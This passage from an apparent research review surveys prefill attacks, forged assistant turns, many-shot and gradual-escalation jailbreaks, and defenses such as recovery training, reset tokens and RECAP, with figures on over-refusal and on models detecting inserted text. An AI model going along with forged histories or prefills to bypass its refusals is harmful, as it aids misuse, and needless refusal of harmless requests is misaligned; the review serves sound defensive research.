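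Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that harmful examples act like a brief fine-tuning on harmful data, with each example pushing the model's internal state a little further from the region where it refuses. They measured a steady drift in two models as the history grew from 1 to 16 exchanges. But their equation, as written, doesn't predict this drift, because it divides the total push by the number of examples. The result is an average, which would stay about the same size however long the history became.

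SafeEnd barely changed scores on general tests of maths, knowledge and long documents, and the two fine-tuning methods each lowered them by a few points. None of these tests specifically measures learning from examples, so they don't show whether a refusal at the end would disrupt a format that a developer had taught with twenty sample exchanges.

### Recovery examples in a large released model

At least one company, Reflection AI, has trained a large model on conversations in which earlier turns contain harmful content. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how it did this for Beam, an openly released model with 501 billion parameters. Another model, given the company's safety policy, writes candidate replies, and a judge discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. The safety data includes the remaining replies but not the policy, so Beam has to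 apply the policy's principles without seeing its text.

In multi-turn conversations, Reflection AI rewrites and trains on only the last reply, as Ackerman and Panickssery did. The earlier turns can then include harmful answers while the model learns to recover and refuse. The company mentions prefill attacks as one case where this helps.

Reinforcement learning followed, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one and at least one harmful turn in every multi-turn task. This training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced compliance with harmless requests by 10.5%. Reflection AI then used distillation to merge this model with a more capable one, which restored most of the lost compliance with harmless requests but erased about half of the gain in refusals. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless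 ones.

Model size also affected the trade-off. Reflection AI trained safety models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters on the same data. The larger model's over-refusal was 48.7% lower in relative terms, and its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. Small models may therefore over-refuse after such training partly because they are less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

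All these figures describe the company's safety training as a whole, so they don't show how much the recovery examples contributed or whether those examples flattened the many-exchange curve. The curve's slope matters more for Beam than for Llama 3.1 8B, because Beam can read a million tokens at once. That is enough for about 8,000 fabricated exchanges at the roughly 125 tokens per exchange implied by Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate.

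### When every earlier turn is genuine

A user can also lead a model into compliance without fabricating anything. Each request goes slightly further than the last, and the model's own mild replies make the next request look acceptable. Signatures and server-held histories cannot help here, because the model did write every assistant turn. Training a model to reconsider its earlier turns might help, since that would not depend on who wrote them.

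Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each of three open models play a persistent user pursuing one of two harmful aims. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% by the end of 51-reply conversations. According to an automatic classifier, the simulated user's messages generally became safer over the same period, so the decline does not simply reflect harsher requests. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions reinforced the decline, but caution that a message can look harmless and still pursue the original aim.

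Models sometimes give a safe reply after an unsafe one without special training. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports on 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. But of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 (about one in five) had a safe third reply. The third question may have been easier to answer safely, so this need not mean that the models corrected themselves.

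In a comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, MTSA and MUSE reduced the success of gradual escalation and of long fabricated histories by about the same amount. This is the most direct evidence that training helps with escalation. If another group confirms the result, it would suggest that a model can learn to recover from a bad history whether or not it wrote that history itself.

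## Training a model to abandon a harmful reply it has begun

Few researchers have trained models on fabricated histories, but many more have studied a simpler case, where the harmful text begins the reply the model is still writing. A model that learns to abandon such a reply has learned to reject some text labeled as its own, and that skill might carry over to completed turns.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

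Ordinary safety training pairs harmful requests with replies that refuse from the first word. Training rarely includes replies that start by agreeing and then refuse, so a model that has begun a harmful reply tends to continue it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) drew attention to this weakness, known as shallow alignment.

A prefill exposes the weakness because it replaces the words in which the model would have refused. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured how often a range of models refused the harmful requests in a standard test set. A harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in fairly recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

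Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, looked for the same weakness by comparing a model's next-token probabilities before and after safety training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, changed the probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a reply. Training on replies that recover from a harmful opening changed the probabilities more evenly across the reply.

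### Recovery examples

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed is a training example in three parts: a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and a refusal. Zhao and colleagues used the same structure. For each harmful request they had both a refusal and a harmful answer. They picked a random length *k*, placed that many tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the assistant's reply, and trained the model to continue with the refusal:

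loss = average of −log P(refusal given the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer).

The loss covers only the refusal, so the model is not trained to write the harmful opening. Because the length of that opening varies, the model learns to refuse at many different points in a reply.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on 110 harmful examples until it complied with harmful requests. The copy then wrote harmful answers to 400 requests, the original model wrote the refusals, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. They added 400 ordinary instructions, weighted four times as heavily as the safety examples, to preserve the model's general abilities.

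The training cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 54.7% to 7.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 34.6% to 1.0% for Gemma 2 2B. On Llama, it also cut the success rates of two attacks that search automatically for wording that gets past a model's safety training, from 30.7% to 14.3% and from 19.8% to 13.6%.

DPO did less well on Llama, where prefills still succeeded 21.0% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain this with the size of the push that DPO gives the model in each update. Let *r* be how likely a reply is now relative to how likely it was before training, and let *β* be a fixed setting. The push is then proportional to

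*r*(harmful)^*β* / (*r*(refusal)^*β* + *r*(harmful)^*β*).

Once the refusal has gained more than the harmful answer, this fraction shrinks towards zero. Training then stops making the refusal more likely, even if it is still improbable after a harmful opening. The paper's method, DOOR, keeps the push towards the refusal constant and adds a separate penalty for the harmful answer. A variant gives extra weight to words such as "cannot" that shift a reply towards refusal. DOOR and this variant lowered the success rate of prefills on Llama to 5.5% and 3.4%, but most of the improvement had already come from the recovery examples.

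### Harmless requests refused after recovery training

A model can look safe simply by refusing more often, so recovery training also needs testing on harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues used XSTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous but are not, and found that Llama's refusal rate barely changed (40.9% before training and 39.6% after). The starting rate is suspiciously high, because Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B answered 98% of a sample of 50 XSTest requests before any further training. The larger sample that Zhao and colleagues used may include requests that a model ought to refuse.

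Coalson and Hong tested recovery examples on five models against six attacks that disguise or rewrite the user's request. The table gives the average attack success rate, the share of the 50 harmless requests that each model answered, and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, the test of short conversations.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
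|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

Recovery examples lowered the average attack success rate from 28.4% to 11.1%, but three of the five models then refused most of the harmless requests. Each model received only 50 such requests, so small differences mean little, but Llama 3 8B went from answering 49 to answering 13. Gemma 2 9B kept answering all of them, but the training hardly protected it. Qwen2.5 14B became safer without refusing more harmless requests, although one of the six attacks still succeeded against it 43% of the time.

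MT-Bench scores fell by 1.0 to 2.8 points in four of the five models, so the training also seems to have made them worse at conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery found only a tiny drop on the same test after training on long fabricated histories mixed with ordinary conversations. The amount and kind of ordinary data may therefore matter as much as the recovery examples.

Coalson and Hong propose a different remedy. In many models, removing a single direction from the internal states stops the model from refusing. Each round of their method finds such a direction, removes it together with any found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them. After ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When each round of training removed only the latest direction, removing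 all ten afterwards raised it to 97%.

The six attacks succeeded against models trained in this way 1.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% after recovery training. This was not significantly better than another existing defence, at 2.1%. On Llama 3 8B, the new method answered 92% of the harmless requests, but its training data included 200 other XSTest requests, which may explain part of its lead. None of the six attacks inserts completed assistant turns, so the comparison measures how well each defence handles a disguised request and gives little evidence about a forged history.

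### Harmful openings that run to hundreds of tokens

Recovery examples might teach a model to refuse only after openings about as long as those it trained on. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this with harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut the answers at different lengths, used each piece as a prefill, and searched the next 50 tokens for common refusal phrases. A model that changed the subject without using such a phrase would count as failing.

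After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. A published version of the model, trained on recovery examples, refused between 47% and 61% of the time. Recovery training therefore still helps well past the first few words, but its effect fades as the opening gets longer. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers regard as strongly aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Anil and colleagues measured a similar pattern in many-shot attacks, where safety training increased the amount of text an attack needed but did not stop it from eventually working.

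Recovery training is also easy to undo by accident. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless instructions, as a developer might when adapting it to a new task. After 50 training steps, its refusal rate at 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10%.

Their own defence does not change the model's weights. After every 100 tokens the model writes, the server copies the conversation and inserts the marker that opens an assistant turn into the copy. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens there. If they contain a refusal, the server stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the reply continues. After 500-token harmful openings, this raised Gemma's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests, and Claude Sonnet 4's to more than 95%.

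The marker restores refusal partly because safety training puts refusals directly after it. Inserting a new marker puts the model back where it learned to refuse, now with the harmful text in its context as evidence. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues examined the internal states of several families of models during harmful and harmless replies. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of reply more than 99.5% of the time using the state at an inserted marker, while states at the last ordinary token were much less informative.

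In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states at the marker for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped before the reply began and became easier to separate as the reply went on. The model therefore has information that its reply is harmful but does not act on it while continuing a sentence. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 likewise failed to use information it had.

Reading the marker's internal state directly works even better than letting the model write a few words. It kept refusal near 100% for openings of up to 2,500 tokens and added about 25 milliseconds per check. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest requests on Gemma 2 9B, not counting the 14% that the model already refused on its own. The defence only works on a server the operator controls, because anyone who runs the weights can skip the checks.

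These tests all put the harmful text in the current reply. A completed fabricated turn should in one respect be easier to resist, because a new assistant marker always follows it before the model replies. But a new marker is not always enough to restore refusal, since the short fabricated histories that Russinovich and Salem tested worked on most models. One possible reason is that a fabricated turn may only agree to a request, without the hundreds of harmful tokens that made the marker so informative in these tests. The user's next message also comes between the fabricated turn and the marker, and may make the conversation look routine again.

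### A token that discards the reply so far

A model trained on recovery examples leaves the harmful opening in its reply, where the user can read it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a reset token to the vocabulary so that models could discard the opening. When the model writes this token, the server shows the user only what follows it. The model still has the discarded text in its context when it continues, but replies after a reset were almost always safe.

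The training has two stages. The researchers started with harmful requests that each had a safe and an unsafe reply. They cut each unsafe reply at random points until a safety classifier judged the fragment unsafe, then trained the model to follow that fragment with the reset token and the safe reply. The loss excluded the unsafe fragment, as with recovery examples.

The other stage is DPO on pairs of replies. In some pairs, the preferred reply is an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the rejected reply is unsafe. In others, the preferred reply is safe, and the rejected one starts safely, resets and then becomes unsafe. The researchers added the second kind to discourage needless resets. But because the rejected reply also becomes unsafe, a model can learn to prefer the safe reply without learning that the reset was needless. Pairs in which the rejected reply resets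 needlessly but stays safe would teach this more directly, but the researchers did not try them.

Resetting came mainly from the preference stage. On 1,033 harmful requests, the Llama 3 8B model reset in 0.2% of its replies after the supervised stage and in 49.9% after DPO. It gave unsafe replies 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% and 10.8%. On MT-Bench, Llama scored higher than its comparison model (7.12 against 6.68) and Gemma scored slightly lower (4.96 against 5.20).

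Many of the resets were probably false alarms. Without resets, Llama gave an unsafe reply to about 5% of the harmful requests, but with them it reset on about half. Some of these resets may have been warranted, since a model that can undo an unsafe opening may produce more of them. On the harmful requests, resets made users wait about a second longer for the first useful word and cut the server's useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely recovered most of the lost speed with little loss of safety. On harmless test questions, the models almost never reset.

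Resets also protected the models against attacks. The success rate of prefills fell from 85.0% to 2.6% on Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% on Gemma. An attack designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21.0% of the time on Llama, compared with 73.0% without resets. The weakest result was against an automated attack that writes long, natural-sounding prompts, which still succeeded 37.0% of the time on Llama and 60.0% on Gemma.

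A reset discards the whole reply, including any harmless part. Earlier methods reviewed by Zhang, Chi and colleagues remove less. Cundy and Ermon (2023) trained a model to delete one token at a time, and Ye and colleagues (2024) trained one to delete a sentence when it made a mistake in maths. Rewriting only the harmful part of a long answer would save work, but the model would have to recognise both that something was wrong and where the harm began. Zhang, Chi and colleagues chose a single full reset partly because it fits standard training methods.

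A reset can delete text only from the reply in progress, which all four attacks in the study target. It cannot remove a fabricated turn that is already complete. The model would have to distrust that turn without deleting it, and the training gave it no practice in that. The researchers also expect resets to work less well for hallucinations and reasoning errors, because these are harder to recognise than unsafe text. If they are right, a model that readily abandons harmful replies may still defend its factual mistakes.

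### Learning to override flawed reasoning

Reasoning models can defer to a bad start in the reasoning that precedes their answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on five reasoning models of different sizes trained by DeepSeek. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least safe. When the other four had to continue from the first 200 words of the smallest model's reasoning, their average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%.

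Deference can also make a model safer. When the reasoning came from the safest of the five models, the average for the other four rose from 44% to 64%. The paper reports this as a 91.7% improvement, but that figure is the average of each model's relative gain, and most of it comes from the smallest model, which went from 14% to 51%.

Peng and colleagues then trained a model on flawed openings, in a method they call RECAP. For a harmful request, they took the opening from the reasoning of a weakly aligned model that goes along with such requests. For a harmless one, they took it from a model they had trained to be over-cautious. The model being trained continued the reasoning and wrote an answer, and its reward depended only on the answer. Following the opening led to a harmful answer or a needless refusal, so the model earned a high reward only if it departed from the opening's reasoning.

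RECAP uses a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of replies to the same request. A reply's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each update. RECAP trains only on the tokens after the inserted opening, so the model does not learn to write the flawed reasoning itself. Training skips requests whose replies all fail or all succeed, because there are no better and worse replies to compare.

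Peng and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 maths problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests, but none of the maths problems, came with a flawed opening. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, RECAP | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, ordinary | Qwen 14B, RECAP |
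|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, after a flawed opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Safe answers to disguised requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Correct answers to maths problems | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

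RECAP helped most when the test included a flawed opening, but it also helped with disguised requests that had none. The training openings came from a different model than the test openings, so the models had not just learned to recognise one source. In Wu and colleagues' study of arithmetic and Sudoku, models trained on inserted errors often failed to notice their own. However, RECAP's models wrote their own recoveries, while Wu and colleagues' models copied corrections from fixed solutions. The tasks also differ greatly, and harmful text may be easier to notice than a wrong digit.

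Over-refusal did not increase, probably because harmless requests also came with flawed openings that the model had to override. If only harmful requests had them, a model could earn its rewards by becoming suspicious in general. In smaller experiments on Llama 8B, the researchers used flawed openings only for harmful requests, and the model became less helpful on harmless ones as the share of requests with these openings grew.

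In those experiments, safe openings gave worse results than no openings, because the model could earn its reward by following them. Putting a flawed opening on every harmful request worked less well than putting one on half of them, which Peng and colleagues think is because the model then had no practice in starting safe reasoning on its own. Openings of up to 500 words made the model safer, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

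The researchers then tried stronger attacks on the trained models. In one test, they inserted the flawed opening up to three times, telling the model to start again before each repeat. Models trained with RECAP continued to give safe answers more than 97% of the time, while the rate for models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell to 69.7%. In another test, they replaced the model's entire reasoning with flawed text, so that it could only write an answer. Llama 8B answered safely 98.1% of the time with RECAP and 70.3% without it.

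Peng and colleagues attribute RECAP's success to models reflecting on their reasoning more often and revising it midway. In the test with fully replaced reasoning, the model had no chance to reflect and still refused, which suggests that reflection and revision are not the whole explanation. At least part of what the model learned must take effect when it starts the answer.

Both attacks change the reasoning within the current reply, so they do not show how a model trained with RECAP would respond to a completed fabricated turn. Peng and colleagues did not train models to override flawed maths reasoning and leave that to future work, partly because it is harder to decide which flawed steps would teach a model something useful. Training on flawed maths openings and testing on harmful requests, or the reverse, would come close to directly testing whether the two kinds of deference share a cause.

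### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A study by another group supports the idea that RECAP acts mainly on the answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) judged the reasoning and the answer separately. They checked whether the reasoning had at least one sentence that recognised the request's harmful purpose and used that recognition to refuse or change direction. When a version of Qwen3 8B trained with RECAP was given flawed openings, 99.4% of its answers were safe, but only 57.8% of its reasoning traces contained such a sentence.

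Zhou and colleagues use the term deceptive safety alignment when a model's reasoning and its answer differ in safety. The name suggests an intention to mislead, but the measure only counts these mismatches. A model that silently drops a harmful line of reasoning and then refuses can count as deceptive, although it has done what RECAP trained it to do.

Their own method, SARA, also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful request, the reward is

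reward = ½ × (safety of the reasoning) × (1 − *k*/*N*) + ½ × (safety of the answer),

where *N* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the number that come before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. The earlier the model does so, the higher its reward. If it never does, the reasoning earns nothing. Half of the training requests begin with flawed openings, as in RECAP.

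| Test | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, RECAP | Qwen3 8B, SARA | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, RECAP | Qwen 14B, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recognises the harm, after a flawed opening | 53.4 | 57.8 | 75.1 | 32.9 | 70.9 | 77.0 |
| Safe answers, after a flawed opening | 87.9 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Helpful answers to difficult harmless requests | 67.6 | 67.0 | 91.2 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
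| Correct answers on general knowledge | 61.0 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 55.7 | 56.6 |

SARA made the reasoning safer but the answers slightly less safe. If users see only the answers, RECAP may be the better choice. SARA's advantage matters more when people can read the reasoning or when a model uses it to decide what actions to take. Neither method noticeably damaged general knowledge.

On harmless requests, SARA did much better than RECAP with Qwen3 8B, while RECAP scored about the same as the original model. Peng and colleagues reported less over-refusal after RECAP than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but they used different training data and tests. Over-refusal after such training therefore seems to depend on the model and the data as well as the method.

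### Earlier turns that the trained model did not write

Zhou and colleagues also tested an attack that shows the model 16 examples of harmful requests with answers. Under this attack, the original Qwen 14B answered safely 74.8% of the time, and the versions trained with RECAP and SARA did so about 97% of the time. An attacker can put such examples in assistant turns or paste them all into one user message, but the attack would test deference to completed turns only if the examples were in assistant turns. Sixteen examples is also far fewer than the hundreds of exchanges that Anil and colleagues used.

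Zhao and colleagues tested completed turns more directly. They generated conversations of up to ten turns in which a simulated user moved step by step from a mild request to a harmful one, and the untrained base model wrote the assistant's replies. They then gave the same conversations to every trained version and judged only its last reply. The trained models therefore read completed assistant turns written by the base model, not by themselves.

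The table shows the attack success rate on these conversations alongside the rate for harmful prefills. Representation rerouting, which does not rely on recovery examples, disrupts a model's internal states when they resemble those that produce harmful text.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, prefill | Llama 3 8B, earlier turns | Gemma 2 2B, prefill | Gemma 2 2B, earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 55.4% |
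| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 44.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 0.9% | 52.5% |
| DOOR with weighted words | 3.4% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 34.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 21.3% | not tested | not tested |

Training on recovery examples almost eliminated the effect of prefills but barely changed the effect of earlier turns. The Llama test had 94 conversations, so the fall from 52.1% to 51.1% is a difference of one conversation. Giving extra weight to words that turn a reply around helped more, particularly on Gemma, which suggests that some of the ability to recover from prefills can carry over to earlier turns.

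Zhao and colleagues call the success rate of prefills a reliable measure of a model's overall robustness, but their results for representation rerouting count against this. Among the Llama models in the table, the one with rerouting did better than only the untrained model against prefills, but did best by far against earlier turns.

The test has weaknesses. The researchers selected conversations in which the base model had ended up giving a harmful reply, but the same model did so only about half the time when they retested it, so results from a single run on 94 conversations are noisy. The judge also counted a reply as a failure if it helped the user's aim only indirectly, which may have hidden some improvement. Because the conversations escalate gradually, most earlier turns are probably mild, whereas in a fabricated compliance history the assistant agrees to the harmful request itself.

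Zhao and colleagues suggest that the protection did not carry over because their refusal training contained no multi-turn conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery's result fits this explanation, because training on completed fabricated turns did protect their model. But their test histories were long series of harmful answers or insults, so the result does not show that the same training would stop gradual escalation.

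## Whether models can tell inserted turns from their own

Training a model to distrust bad earlier turns could also make it distrust good ones that it wrote. If the model could identify its own turns, it could reject the fabricated ones and still rely on the rest. But a plain text turn doesn't show who wrote it, so the model would have to judge from the words alone.

A model can detect inserted text without resisting it, or resist it without detecting it, just as Ackerman and Panickssery's model could tell the speakers apart but was no better at refusing. A model detects an insertion when it correctly says that someone else inserted the assistant text. It resists when it returns to the answer it would normally give despite that text.

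### A test with harmless preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured detection and resistance separately. A model that refuses to continue a harmful text may be reacting to the harm without detecting an insertion, so the researchers asked each model about harmless choices, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. Each model answered seven rewordings of 1,527 such questions, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences. Seven other models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

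The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model did not prefer. The text was a passage of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, an answer that broke off after about 25 words, or a complete past turn, after which the user asked for one final answer. The tested model had written the text itself when told to argue for that option, so the style was close to its own. This probably makes the text harder to detect than an outsider's.

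To measure resistance, GPT-5 judged whether the model's final choice departed from the inserted text. To measure detection, the researchers told the model afterwards that someone might have tampered with its text and asked whether it had written all of it. The model had to answer at once, without reasoning. They summarise detection as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of insertions detected + share of genuine text recognised as genuine).

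A model that guesses, or that gives the same answer every time, scores 50%.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 detected and what it resisted

Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, but only 9% of the fabricated past turns. It did not flag any genuine replies as inserted. It resisted the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases. The table's two middle columns are the published figures. The outer columns are calculated from those figures and the detection rates, so they are approximate.

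| Inserted text | Detected and resisted | Resisted only | Detected only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24% | 25% | 11% | 40% |
| Start of the answer | 7% | 12% | 28% | 53% |
| Past turn | 5% | 28% | 4% | 63% |

When the insertion was a past turn, the closest case to a forged history, Opus resisted without detecting it 28% of the time and detected it but complied 4% of the time. Detection without resistance was the more common of the two when the insertion was the start of the answer, perhaps because Opus then had to finish a sentence that already took a side. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had replied, so detection without resistance doesn't show that the model knew about the insertion while it was writing.

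When Opus is asked about tampering afterwards, resistance can also lead to detection, because contradicting the fabricated turn gives Opus a sign that something is wrong. Opus cited a contradiction in half of the past-turn cases in which it detected tampering and explained why.

In 53% of the past-turn cases where Opus resisted, it gave its usual answer without commenting on the fabricated one. When it did comment, it sometimes treated the fabricated turn as a view it had really held. In one conversation, the fabricated turn had Opus preferring an open-plan office to a private nook. Opus switched to the nook and explained that its first answer had "leaned toward what sounds good socially".

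Across the eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation of 0.08). Four, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never detected insertions but still resisted some of them.

The detection rates for Opus are a lower bound, because its balanced accuracy on past turns rose from near 50% to around 70% when the researchers let it reason first or explained in detail how insertions work. A warning before the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But when nobody had inserted anything, the warning also made Opus go back on 12% of its past turns, up from 1%.

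### Style for detection, preference for resistance

To find out what makes insertions detectable, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This rewording multiplied Opus's odds of detecting an insertion (the chance of detecting it divided by the chance of missing it) by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%. The odds were only 1.7 times higher when the inserted text argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it.

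Resistance depended far more on the preference than on the style. Arguing against the preference multiplied Opus's odds of resisting by 32, while changing the style made little or no difference. The other two Claude models behaved similarly. Gemini 3 Flash differed in that its detection depended on the preference and not on the style.

Opus rarely detected insertions that imitated its style well. When the researchers showed Opus five of its genuine replies before it wrote the inserted text, its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of an answer, and from 9% to 0% for past turns. Resistance also fell, but by less. Opus detected 93% of insertions written in pirate dialect. Gemma 3 27B, which rarely detected ordinary insertions, flagged 96% of those in a cutesy internet style. Models that seem unable to detect insertions may therefore need a larger difference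 in style.

Anyone who copies a model's style well enough can avoid detection by style. Resistance depends on what the inserted text argues, which a forger cannot change without defeating the purpose of the forgery. But Opus resisted less on questions where its preference was less stable, even though it detected inserted turns about as often. A fabricated turn is therefore likely to have the most influence where the model has no firm answer of its own.

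### Task success and hidden formatting

Results from more realistic transcripts are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 transcripts in which an assistant repaired software, carried out other tasks or chatted, and asked models whether they had written the assistant's turns. Opus 4.5 did best on the software repairs but was close to chance on the chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse.

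Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and those in the Gemini family, were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. They may have been partly judging whether the work was good enough to be theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

When the testing software reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added tags that were visible only in the raw data. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason to think it had not written the messages, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags. A high detection score can therefore come from traces left by the testing software.

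Opus 4.5 also judged that 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had behaved very badly were not its own. There were no genuine transcripts of such behaviour for comparison, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and a model that rejected every transcript of bad behaviour would have scored just as well.

To remove such differences, the researchers gave 14 models the same conversations, with some of the assistant turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of rating a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one. However, the original turns came from public collections, so the tested models hadn't written those either. The result shows that some models can spot a turn that doesn't belong in a conversation, which is a different skill from recognising their own. When asked only to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replaced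 turns, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

### Asking a model whether it meant a harmful reply

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied insertions that make a model comply with a harmful request. They inserted harmful prefills into the replies of ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,085 requests from four safety benchmarks. After the model completed its reply, they asked it in a user message, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A classifier then labeled whether each answer claimed the reply was intended.

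On the requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. The rate ranged from 5.9% for Qwen3 4B to 77.1% for Gemma 3 4B. A low rate is not necessarily a sign of recognition, because a model may disown everything. Qwen3 4B claimed only 14.2% of the replies it had written without a prefill. The researchers therefore use the difference:

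recognition gap = P(claim given no prefill) − P(claim given a prefill).

On the same requests, the ten models also did poorly on genuine replies, claiming on average only 48% of those they wrote without a prefill. Qwen3 14B was the most selective, claiming 86.8% of its genuine replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. The gap between the two rates was under 10 percentage points for the three smallest models, and it was negative for Gemma 3 4B.

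There are two reasons not to read too much into the 25.3% average. First, the model wrote everything after the opening of a prefilled reply, so a model that claims the reply as its own is not plainly wrong. Second, the classifier counted some doubtful answers as claims. Of the Qwen answers it counted as claims across all the requests, 62.5% mainly restated the model's ethical principles, and one denied that the model produces inappropriate content at all. The models therefore probably stood by harmful replies less often than the average suggests.

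### Recognition as a late refusal

When models disowned a prefilled reply, they often gave safety-related reasons. Llama models cited their policies in 51% of these answers, and Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety protocols in 53%. Qwen models mostly wrote that they had not intended the reply, without giving a more specific reason. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the models were judging the text harmful and refusing it afterwards, without recognising that someone had inserted it.

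To test this, they removed the direction that refusal depends on, as Coalson and Hong did. As a control, they removed random directions instead. They also repeated the test on the unaltered models with harmless prefills unrelated to the request. The table gives the recognition gap in percentage points over all 1,085 requests.

| Model | Harmful prefill | Harmless prefill | Harmful prefill, refusal direction removed | Harmful prefill, random direction removed |
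|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | 14.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 34.2 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

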